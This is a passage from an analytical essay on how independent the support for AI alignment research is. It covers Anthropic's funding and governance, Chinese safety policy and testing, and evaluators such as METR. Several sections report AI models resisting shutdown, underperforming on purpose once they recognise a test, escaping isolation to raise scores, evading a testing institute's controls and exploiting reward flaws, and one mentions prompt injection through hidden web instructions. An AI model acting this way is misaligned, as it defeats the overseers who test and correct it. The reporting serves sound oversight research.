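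Tallinn led the round, which raised $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz took part, as did former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. (Schmidt's foundation now backs the British Alignment Project. It looks like one of the more independent names on that list, but Schmidt had put money into an AI safety company four years earlier.)

Anthropic announced its $580 million second round, led by FTX's Sam Bankman-Fried, on 29 April 2022, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022). Tallinn invested again. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, put FTX's investment at $500 million, at least 15 times what its Future Fund gave to AI safety in 2022. After FTX collapsed, its administrators sold the stake for $884 million to repay customers.

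Together the two rounds raised $704 million, more than twice the $336 million that Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety, according to the survey of grant records. Not all of the money raised came from the original patrons, and investors hope to get their money back. Still, anyone who counts only grants will greatly underestimate what the patrons put into the field before ChatGPT.

Anthropic had no product for these investors to test. Dario Amodei told Kahn that at first the founders had no idea how they would make money. By the second round, Anthropic had about 40 employees and had produced research on the inner workings of small models, methods for making models "helpful and harmless", and a dataset that other laboratories could use for preference training. An investor could have read and judged this work, but Tallinn and FTX were already funding research on AI risk, so their investments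 mostly reflect the same judgment as their grants.

The founders' departure from OpenAI is somewhat better evidence. They gave up good jobs at a leading company, and some had just helped build GPT-3, so they knew the technology as well as anyone. However, Amodei and Olah had co-written *Concrete Problems*, so for someone who had read it in 2016, Anthropic's founding would have shown that they were sincere but given little evidence that they were right.

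Anthropic grew out of alignment research rather than adopting it, so listing it as an adopter counts the field's own researchers as outsiders who were persuaded.

### Karnofsky's route from donor to employee

Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy while it became the field's largest funder. He was then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, where he wrote about voluntary commitments such as Anthropic's safety policy, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky* page. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on that policy, reporting to Jared Kaplan. Anthropic did not announce the hire, and Mathews and Goldman first reported it after he updated his LinkedIn profile. He was already married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and has disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

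Anthropic had good reasons to hire Karnofsky, given his part in developing safety frameworks. But the apparent endorsements of the idea by a large foundation, a respected think tank and an AI company came largely from him rather than from three independent sources.

### The trustees

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against the public's. In 2023 it added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in the company and would gradually gain the power to choose a majority of its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search.

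| First trustees | Position in 2023 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND | Left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | Left in April 2024 for the US AI Safety Institute |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US, an effective altruism charity | Left by January 2026 |
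| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a global health charity | Left by January 2026 |
| Neil Buddy Shah | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Stayed on as chair |

Matheny, Christiano and Robinson all had close links to the field or to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy had given RAND $5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion, and Christiano had been an adviser to Open Philanthropy and Karnofsky's housemate. These trustees' willingness to serve is therefore not evidence that outsiders had examined Anthropic's methods and approved of them, though the trustees had the expertise to ask hard questions and could still have been strict with the company.

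Later trustees were less connected to these founders, investors and donors. They include Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist, and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who was then president of the Carnegie Endowment. He had co-led the group whose report informed California's SB 53. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company.

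Trustees with such reputations need Anthropic's approval less, but they are also less able to judge a training method for themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI safety closely, calls the Trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised similar doubts about the Trust's power well before the share offering.

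On paper, the Trust has considerable power. According to Anthropic, directors appointed by the Trust became a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan joined. But under the terms described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, a company owned by the founders gets 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Since 2023, large enough majorities of shareholders have also been able to change the Trust without the trustees' consent. If the trustees ever delayed a profitable model because they found the safety evidence weak, that would be much more informative than the directors they have appointed.

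### Companies with weaker ties

Meta, xAI and Amazon are better places to look for independent adoption, although none is a complete outsider.

| | Links to the field | Adopted | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Moskovitz co-founded it but left in 2008 | Preference training; a safety framework | The EU's code of practice |
| xAI | Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and pledged $10 million for AI safety research in 2015 | Preference training; a safety framework; the EU code's safety chapter; American pre-release testing, from 2026 | The rest of the EU code |
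| Amazon | Major investor in Anthropic | Preference training; a safety framework; the EU code; support for the British Alignment Project | |

Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice the combined number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory. This is a rough measure of how much the companies' social ties to effective altruism differ.

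In 2024, all three companies in the table signed the Seoul commitments, which called for published frameworks by the Paris summit the following February. Each published one that month. Meeting a government deadline is not a sign that they had studied the science of dangerous capabilities and found it convincing. They could at least check the effect of preference training on their own products.

None of the three appears to have built anything comparable to Anthropic's research on supervising models that know more than people do. Their rejection of this research is informative only if they examined it first. Meta did compare different ways of training on preferences, but there is no sign that any of the three tested debate, for example, and found that it failed. Companies without ties to the field may adopt only what improves their products or satisfies governments, which would fit the commercial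 convenience and policy fashion explanations very well. But these three may also have been less worried about future systems, or more willing to let Anthropic and Google pay for the research.

### What customers and investors tested

Anthropic stopped depending on its early backers long ago. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion by October 2026, so the first two rounds supplied about 0.5% of that. Its revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). In the third quarter alone it took in $17.0 billion, but had an operating loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

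Effective altruists didn't generate that revenue. Kahn describes several customers that compared Claude with its rivals. The design company Figma had built many of its early AI features with OpenAI's models but chose Claude for a prototyping tool because Claude was better at writing code. The drug company Novo Nordisk evaluated many models before building a system around Claude that cut the time to compile a clinical trial report from at least 12 weeks to about 10 or 15 minutes. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI, which gave it a reason to prefer OpenAI's models, but it switched to Claude for spreadsheets and presentations.

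Some customers were also buying something closer to alignment. A Salesforce executive told Kahn that clients in finance and health care had pushed for closer ties with Anthropic because they considered its model more secure. Businesses want a model that follows instructions, keeps secrets and resists jailbreaks, and they soon notice when it doesn't. Their choice supports the claim that Anthropic's methods, including constitutional AI, work on everyday behaviour. (Anthropic also uses separate programs to block dangerous requests, so the training methods can't take all the credit.)

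Customers are unlikely to discover how a model behaves in situations they never put it in. A bank that uses Claude to update old software, for example, has no reason to check whether the model would sabotage safety research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was on sale when Kahn's article appeared in December 2025, and Anthropic later found that the model misbehaved in unfamiliar test situations. The article does not mention any customer noticing this.

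By then, Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic and Google $3 billion, and both could afford to investigate more thoroughly. They also supply Anthropic with chips and data centres, so they benefit from its growth whether or not its alignment methods work. Google makes a competing model. Without a separate technical review, their investments show confidence in Anthropic's business but not in its alignment methods.

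The share offering might have been a better test, because a company that takes safety seriously could cost its investors a lot of money. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's public benefit status could lead some investors to discount the stock. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that Anthropic asks job applicants how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. One candidate admitted that they would not be happy.

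The filing contained little to prepare investors for such a sacrifice. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger from AI and its willingness to pay for safety, and that it would slow down only as part of an industry-wide agreement. He is a critic with strong views, but he is probably right about the emphasis, since the filing was meant to sell shares. Buyers may have been betting that safety would never become very expensive.

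Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's core business plan is for its models to help build their successors, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this. A company in that position might go ahead even with serious doubts about its alignment methods. The plan therefore may not mean that Anthropic endorses the sufficiency claim, even though it relies on models for work that people may be largely unable to check.

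### How the money returns

Kaplan recalls that he and Dario Amodei discussed which charities do the most good while sharing a car to an event as doctoral students. Pollard (2026) tells this story in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* because the founders now have a fortune to give away. Each founder has pledged to donate 80% of their Anthropic shares.

The seven founders together hold about 1.69 billion shares, worth about $140 billion at the offering price of $83. The 80% they have pledged is worth about $112 billion, which is 14 times the roughly $8 billion that Coefficient Giving has directed to all causes since 2014. If the founders gave 1% of the pledged amount to AI safety each year, they would roughly match what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

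Sataua points out that the pledges are voluntary and revocable, and that Anthropic hasn't specified when the founders will donate or to whom. Donating wouldn't end their control of the company either, since a founder who gives away 98% of their shares can still help decide how the founders' joint votes are cast.

Employees may give sooner. According to NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth*, Dario Amodei has written that they have pledged shares worth billions of dollars, and Anthropic matches their gifts with its own shares. Many of its 5,300 employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund.

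Much of this money may go to causes unrelated to AI. The charities preparing for it include GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, and the Wild Animal Initiative, which studies the welfare of wild animals. Some has gone into politics. Transformer reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety laws, and that employees gave $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians. Two of the four, Scott Wiener and Alex Bores, sponsored the California and New York laws on safety frameworks.

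The older donors also have a stake in Anthropic's success. Pollard reports that a spokesperson for Moskovitz and Tuna said they had moved their Anthropic shares into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. This removes their private interest, but if the non-profit still holds the shares, the amount it can give away rises and falls with Anthropic's share price.

### Can a company's staff pay for its judges?

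Anthropic's safety policy recommends that companies commission reviews from independent bodies with no financial interest in them. The obvious candidates are non-profits that test models or check safety claims. Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, noted that many Anthropic employees are socially integrated into the AI safety community and could become "a major source of donations" for such groups. The publication Transformer examined the possible consequences.

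Even without threats from donors, a reviewer who relied on gifts of Anthropic shares, or of money from selling them, would know that a damning report could reduce both the donors' goodwill and their wealth. Donors could also shape the field by choosing whom to support. One forum commenter expected donors to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". According to Transformer, PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, and MIRI, one of the oldest alignment research groups, are unlikely to receive much. Groups whose work helps Anthropic look responsible could receive a great deal. Even a scrupulous reviewer might lose public trust if critics could portray it as a lobbying arm of Anthropic's shareholders.

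Some organisations restrict funding from AI companies and their staff. METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives and the people it works with directly on major risk decisions. It says it has been stricter in practice and has turned down donations. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on donations from these companies' staff when Transformer asked.

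An evaluator with a rule against direct gifts from Anthropic employees could still accept their money through an intermediary. Coefficient Giving now invites wealthy donors to contribute to funds for particular causes, including AI safety. Many Anthropic employees also have access to donor-advised funds, and a gift made through one can reach a charity without a public record of who gave it, as the Horizon Institute's tax filings show.

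The people who welcome these donations have a reasonable case. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and a harsh critic of effective altruism, would be "very enthusiastic" about Anthropic employees spending their money on improving their own industry, because they understand it better than they understand global poverty. But he doubts that paying people to hold you accountable will work without industry-wide accountability mechanisms. Employees who fear misaligned AI may also want stricter tests than their managers do. The field already depends heavily on one donor, Coefficient Giving, which has asked for more funders to correct its "blind spots". Thousands of employees deciding separately might support work that it would reject.

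That last argument depends on the employees thinking for themselves. If they give their money to Coefficient Giving, or follow its recommendations, having more donors will add hardly any independent judgment. Even if they choose separately, they could make the same mistakes, because so many of them share a worldview with the people they would be funding. In either case, the new money would come from people whose wealth comes from one of the companies under review.

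Employees could make their donations more convincing by supporting work that is bad for Anthropic. For example, they could fund mathematicians to look for flaws in the methods it favours, or keep funding an evaluator after it published a report that lowered its share price. They could also give a grant to PauseAI, which would be even more surprising.

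## China: state, university and company work on frontier AI safety

Chinese officials and developers look more independent of Anthropic than reviewers who live on donations from its staff would. They owe little to the donors who funded alignment research, and they compete with the American companies those donors backed. They also have a reason to dismiss the field's worries. The Washington think tank SCSP reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among the American AI leaders who called for slower development in September 2026 (*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, 2026). China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", and state media called it a "Cold War playbook".

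In the same month, however, a Chinese standards committee wrote that AI was beginning to accelerate its own improvement, and that people should watch for it advancing beyond their ability to foresee and control it. If a rival had examined the danger independently and reached this conclusion, that would be unusually good evidence that the danger is real. How good depends largely on where the committee got its information and on what Chinese officials mean by "safety".

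### Three meanings of *anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and officials use it for at least three goals. All three appear in the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards.

| Goal | Examples of risks in the framework |
|---|---|
| Control of content | An attacker gets past a model's safeguards and makes it produce illegal information |
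| Security of systems | Chips and software contain hidden flaws; foreign export controls cut off supplies |
| Human control of AI | A model refuses to shut down or hides its abilities from testers |

Of these goals, only human control of AI is relevant to alignment research, and officials often put the others first. In an essay that September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six kinds of AI risk, beginning with political security. According to SCSP, he warned that a convincing fabrication about a senior leader could spread quickly and set off unrest. He proposed stronger party leadership and more domestic technology rather than slower development.

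Warnings about OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, show the same mixture. China's computer emergency team warned that hidden instructions in web pages could make the agent leak data. A week later, the security ministry's "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" added that OpenClaw could spread misinformation, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI.

The word "alignment" can be ambiguous too. TC260 lists false or biased training data as a threat to a model's "value alignment", and illegal output as one possible result. Developers can use preference training to satisfy a censor as easily as to make a model honest, so a Chinese company that trains its models on human preferences may have adopted a technique from alignment research for a purpose unrelated to the researchers' concerns.

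### What the government has written down

The Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety in July 2024. Two months later, TC260 published the first version of its framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In it, TC260 said it could not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control. In 2025, TC260 added the possibility of a sudden "leap" in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces these changes and cites a later commentary on the CAC's website that linked the loss-of-control principle to threats to human survival.

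Senior politicians have used similar language. Ding Xuexiang, one of the party's seven top leaders, told the World Economic Forum in Davos in 2025 that unchecked competition in AI was a "gray rhino", meaning a likely danger that people neglect. According to AI Safety in China, he compared development without safety to driving on a highway with faulty brakes. President Xi Jinping said at Shanghai's annual AI conference in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control.

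The framework's 2026 version adds reported incidents to these scenarios. TC260 describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and others that did worse on purpose once they recognised a test. It also describes models that escaped isolation and broke into real systems to improve their test scores. OpenAI's models had done much the same to Hugging Face that summer.

TC260 cites only "industry reports" for all of this. American and British testers had already published examples of each behaviour, so the committee was probably repeating their evidence. Its agreement shows that Chinese experts took the reports seriously when they could have dismissed them, but it adds no new observations of the danger.

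The framework isn't binding. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, describes it as a yardstick that regulators can hold companies to, in an interview reposted by 华侨网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the previous version might preview technical standards and possibly regulations. But TC260 also calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority". According to AI Safety in China, one major state-affiliated think tank accepts that very capable AI could escape control but gives this risk medium-to-low priority because it considers it unlikely soon.

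Some rules for AI agents are more concrete. In May 2026, the CAC and other agencies told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and said that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. These measures would be just as useful against a badly written or hijacked agent as against a misaligned one. A 90-page report on agents by the standards committee mostly concerns data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and cascading failures (AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*).

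Policy fashion can't fully explain the government's interest, because TC260 was already worried in 2019, four years before the summit at Bletchley Park, that autonomy might lead algorithms to improve themselves. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was available in Chinese by then, so the committee may not have come up with the idea on its own. Fashion better explains the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions formed in early 2025 as their counterpart to foreign safety institutes. The association looks more like a way to represent China abroad than a laboratory like Britain's institute. In July 2025, it hosted the Shanghai conference's first plenary session on AI safety, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that people might misuse AI to make weapons of mass destruction, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*.

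### The Shanghai laboratory's tests

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, tested 18 models from seven developers and reported the results in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Eight of the models were Chinese, nine were American and one was French.

The tests follow a framework that the laboratory wrote with Concordia AI. For each danger, evaluators consider where people will use the model, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities would make the harm possible. They then set a *red line*, which is an intolerable outcome, and a *yellow line*, which is an early warning, usually a scenario that could lead to that outcome. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and needs only routine monitoring. In the yellow zone, its developer should strengthen safeguards and limit access. In the red zone, the developer should suspend development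 or deployment until the risk is under control.

In the test of self-replication, for example, an AI agent tries to copy its weights (the numbers that make up the model), its code and its running environment to another machine without human help. Other tests look for models that lie under pressure or deliberately underperform. The laboratory reached these results:

| Danger | Result in July 2025 |
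|---|---|
| Cyberattacks; uncontrolled AI research | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication; deception and scheming | Most models in the green zone, some reasoning models in the yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models in the yellow zone |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone |

No model crossed a red line, but newer models had lower safety scores for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion between agents.

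Anthropic's policy has a similar structure, and the company had landed in the same grey zone on biology two months earlier.

The two documents differ most in who has to act. Anthropic tests its own products and can delay them. The laboratory mostly tested other organisations' models and could not make DeepSeek or OpenAI suspend anything. Its rule about suspension is firmer than Anthropic's has been since February 2026, but the rule had no consequences for the laboratory because no model was in the red zone. The laboratory also made some of its own choices about which dangers to test for. It tested for persuasion, which OpenAI had dropped from its safety framework in April 2025.

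Still, the laboratory worked with Western ideas and tools. It cited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and METR on frontier risks, and ran some of its tests with Inspect, the British institute's software. To assess the risk of uncontrolled AI research, it looked for models that appear to share their developer's aims while secretly pursuing a "mesa-objective". Western alignment researchers coined that term in 2019 for a goal a model acquires in training, which may differ from the one its developer intended.

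The Shanghai tests are therefore a partial check. They could have shown that a Western company had misreported its model's abilities, or found nothing worrying about deception or self-replication, but they could not reveal a mistake in how the whole field thinks about deception. The laboratory has continued the work and published an updated version, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), in February.

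### University research

*The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a report by Concordia, counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months. Eleven research groups wrote a substantial share of them. The subjects included making models forget dangerous knowledge and testing them for a tendency to seek power.

Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University adapted RLHF. Ordinary preference training often combines helpfulness and harmlessness in a single score, although the two can conflict. The group's version trains one network to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then makes answers as helpful as possible while keeping average harm below a set limit. Like Meta when it chose DPO, the group examined RLHF rather than just copying it.

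Members of the group later published a less favourable result. When they trained aligned models a little further on other data, the models drifted back towards the behaviour they had learned from raw text, and larger models drifted more. This bears on the sufficiency claim because a technique that is easier to undo in larger models is a poor basis for controlling very capable ones. The work won a best-paper award in 2025 at ACL, a leading language-processing conference, so it passed outside review of a kind that many Western alignment researchers skip.

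More recently, a Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that the laboratory found the basic ingredients of a loss of human control and ways to measure them. A model can have these ingredients without being dangerous yet, but the finding supports the problem claim more directly than a minister's speech does.

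These studies show that alignment is a real research subject in China, with groups that contribute methods and criticism, but not that Chinese scientists in general regard it as urgent.

### What companies test and publish

Zhipu, also called Z.AI, was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the Seoul commitments. In December 2024, DeepSeek and other Chinese developers signed domestic safety commitments coordinated by the AI Industry Alliance of China. A state think tank has a leading role in the alliance, so refusing would have annoyed people close to the companies' regulators. As with the Seoul commitments, signing is weak evidence of what a company believes.

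For some time, Chinese companies published very little about frontier safety. None of the twelve frameworks in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* is Chinese. According to SCSP, DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for frontier risks but did not publish the results. SCSP thinks Chinese developers worry more about breaking content rules than about distant catastrophes. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases from 2021 to mid-September 2026, in which only 3.6%, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer.

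Several leading companies did more in the autumn of 2026. The steps in this table are from Thorbecke's account, except for the detail about Tencent's training data, which is from Chang (2026), *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety*.

| Company | What it did | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Published 81 pages on its Hy4 model, including outside tests of frontier risks; limited the cybersecurity material in its training data | Several, including misuse |
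| DeepSeek | Commissioned an outside test of whether V4 Pro could escape human control | Loss of control |
| Moonshot | Reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro | Misuse |
| Zhipu | Reviewed GLM 5.3's security before releasing its weights in stages | Probably misuse |
| Alibaba | Added safeguards to its newest model and kept the most powerful version closed | Unclear |

Moonshot gave up hacking ability that some customers would have paid for, which is more persuasive than signing a commitment. But making a model worse at hacking limits the harm people can do with it and doesn't make it better aligned. Alibaba might have kept its best model closed to make money from it. DeepSeek's test is the most relevant to alignment, since the company paid someone to look for loss of control in its own product. The strength of that evidence depends on who ran the test and whether DeepSeek would have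 delayed the model after a bad result.

The companies may also have been preparing for new rules. Chinese officials recently announced plans for a law covering AI from development to use. A developer that expects inspections has good reason to produce safety reports early, whatever it thinks of the danger.

In November 2026, Zhipu went further than the others by helping to write the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which adapts the Shanghai approach to models that anyone can download. Western frameworks are usually written for developers who can monitor how customers use a model, block dangerous requests and withdraw the model after an accident. A company that has released the weights can do none of this. Users can remove the safeguards on purpose, or weaken them by accident when they train the model on harmless data. Tse and colleagues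 therefore want developers to trigger the warnings at lower levels of ability than they would for a closed model.

This is a real contribution from a company whose business differs from Anthropic's. But Tse and colleagues omit loss of control from their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears. The choice is defensible, although it also suits a company that releases its weights.

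Developers have a commercial interest in solving some alignment problems. According to a headline in AI Safety in China, DeepSeek has worked on stopping its agents from exploiting flaws in how their training scores them. Exploiting such flaws, as the boat in the lagoon did, makes an agent worse at its job. Behaviour that customers don't notice seems to get less attention. The newsletter reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving across the models it tracks, while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

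### Concordia AI and the scientists' dialogues

Concordia is involved in nearly all the contact between Chinese and Western work on AI safety. It wrote the framework behind the Shanghai tests with the laboratory, and the open-weight framework with Zhipu. It also runs a platform that rates models for frontier risks, and publishes the newsletter and annual reports through which many foreigners follow Chinese AI safety. Because Concordia helped produce all these documents, a reader might mistake them for several independent Chinese endorsements of frontier safety.

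Brian Tse, Concordia's founder, was previously an affiliate of GovAI, an Open Philanthropy grantee. Concordia calls itself an independent social enterprise, but that description doesn't identify its funders. An observer would need to know who they are before treating Concordia as a source with no ties to the original funders. Its staff do work with people in the Western network. Concordia's Kwan Yee Ng and Apollo Research's Charlotte Stix both contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the British institute hosts the report's secretariat.

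Senior scientists have a separate channel, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023. Yoshua Bengio convened the first meeting with Andrew Yao, a prize-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua University, and others. FAR.AI, an American non-profit that Open Philanthropy has funded, helped organise the meetings. It also co-hosted a workshop on open-weight models with Concordia in Shanghai in 2026.

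Participants in the dialogues met in Beijing in March 2024 and proposed red lines for AI: systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive their makers. The Shanghai laboratory's list of dangers, published 16 months later, covers all of these except seeking power. The overlap suggests that the laboratory drew on ideas Chinese and Western scientists were already discussing.

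Because of this contact, Yao's agreement, the Shanghai list and Concordia's reports are partly the result of the same conversation with Western researchers. Chinese agreement still has some value, since Yao had a long career and a high reputation before the dialogues began and could have told his Western colleagues that their fears were silly.

China may become less useful as a source of independent support for alignment research. In May 2026, Coefficient Giving was hiring grantmakers with a background in China, according to a job notice in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* If it becomes a large funder of Chinese safety research, that research may improve, but its support for the field will count for less.

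### Whose control?

According to Stan (2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*), Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing. U.S. and Chinese officials then held a dialogue on AI around the time of Xi's visit to Washington that September. Roytburg (2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*) calls it the first between the two countries, although their officials had met on AI in Geneva in 2024.

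After the September visit, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and regular talks on "super intelligence", with the next meeting due by November. The channel could matter if one country's AI system attacked the other's networks without orders. But neither side agreed to slow down, and Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. China's account of the meeting included a single line about AI, which called for the countries to communicate more, prevent the security risks of AI and keep it "always under human control". Trump said some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, Thorbecke reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve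 humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

Sceptics have good reasons to discount such statements. Hardly anyone would publicly argue for AI beyond human control, so the phrase makes China look responsible without requiring it to give anything up. SCSP asks whose control Xi means, and suspects that the party's immediate concern is its own command over information and social order. The government also wants the use of AI agents and similar products to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, which suggests that it doesn't expect them to escape human control. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the party's political goals constrain Chinese scientists and companies, and that parts of the party's idea of safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. SCSP is not neutral, since Eric Schmidt founded it to help America compete in technology, but its point about the word *anquan*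 is sound.

Thorbecke replies that a party obsessed with control has little reason to let autonomous machines threaten its power. On this view, Chinese officials could fear misaligned AI without sharing Western values or caring about diplomacy. Diplomacy also doesn't explain why TC260 gave Chinese developers a detailed description of models that resist shutdown, nor does censorship explain why the Shanghai laboratory tested whether models could copy themselves. Imitation could still explain both.

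Chinese officials accepted the warning about loss of control but rejected the call for a slowdown. They may have considered both and found only the warning convincing. But a government that ignored the evidence altogether might have made the same choice, because a slowdown would have required large sacrifices and accepting the warning required none.

In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the controls on a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. British testers found the problem, but the model was Chinese, so Chinese officials could not dismiss it as a fault in American products.

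## METR, Apollo and the supply of independent evaluators

British testers caught Kimi K3 getting around its controls because they had the model, enough computing power and people who knew what to look for. All of these are scarce outside the AI companies. When a company hires an alignment researcher, supporters of the field can cite the hire as adoption, but the public may lose someone who could have said whether the company's methods work. If this happens often enough, the field will look better supported while fewer people can test it.

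### Where the checkers work

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, by Stephen McAleese, estimates that the equivalent of 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. Some of them worked for independent evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute, which didn't exist in 2022, has more than 100 technical staff, and METR has about 35 employees.

The companies grew much faster. Anthropic had about 40 employees in the spring of 2022 and now has 5,300, or about 150 for each person at METR. Most Anthropic employees don't work on alignment, so the ratio exaggerates the mismatch. METR has still become much smaller relative to a company it checks, but it is less clear whether independent researchers make up a smaller share of the whole field, because governments have been hiring too.

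Evaluators also lose people to the AI companies, and a non-profit can't match Anthropic's offer of shares. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's best-known paper, lists an author who did the work at METR but had since moved to Anthropic. Tomek Korbak of the British institute and Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research led another 2025 paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which urged developers to keep models' written reasoning open to inspection. Both were working at OpenAI a year later. Some people move the other way, including METR's founder, Beth Barnes, who came from OpenAI.

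Even an evaluator with plenty of talented staff would lack the companies' data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that anyone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see normal progress apart from a single jump when Mythos appeared. Unreleased models' scores make a lasting acceleration look much more likely, but an outsider could not have plotted those scores without Anthropic's help.

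### Who pays METR and Apollo

METR takes no cash from AI companies. In 2024 it announced about $17 million from the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists brought together by the conference organiser TED. A year later, METR (2025) was seeking about $5 million for each of its three lines of work, which cover capabilities, monitoring and risk assessment. Apollo, which started in London in 2023 and specialises in testing models for deception, received some of its first funding from Open Philanthropy.

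In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access their own employees have, and compared the arrangement to supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic and too easy to throw out. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties to a company would probably have to decline to audit it.

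Gyges also objects to METR's funding. METR accepts free tokens, the product AI companies sell, and it received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Coefficient Giving's main donors invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the RAND money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

The tokens seem a minor problem, since METR can use them for research but not to pay salaries. The shared donor is more serious, because METR's judgment that advanced AI is dangerous comes from the same network as Anthropic's and adds little to it. METR can still discover specific mistakes by individual companies. Its dependence on access may be harder to fix than its dependence on donors, because an evaluator that loses a donor can look for another, but only Anthropic can give it access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

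### What they may see and publish

METR's confidentiality policy sorts information into six levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename, according to METR (2026).

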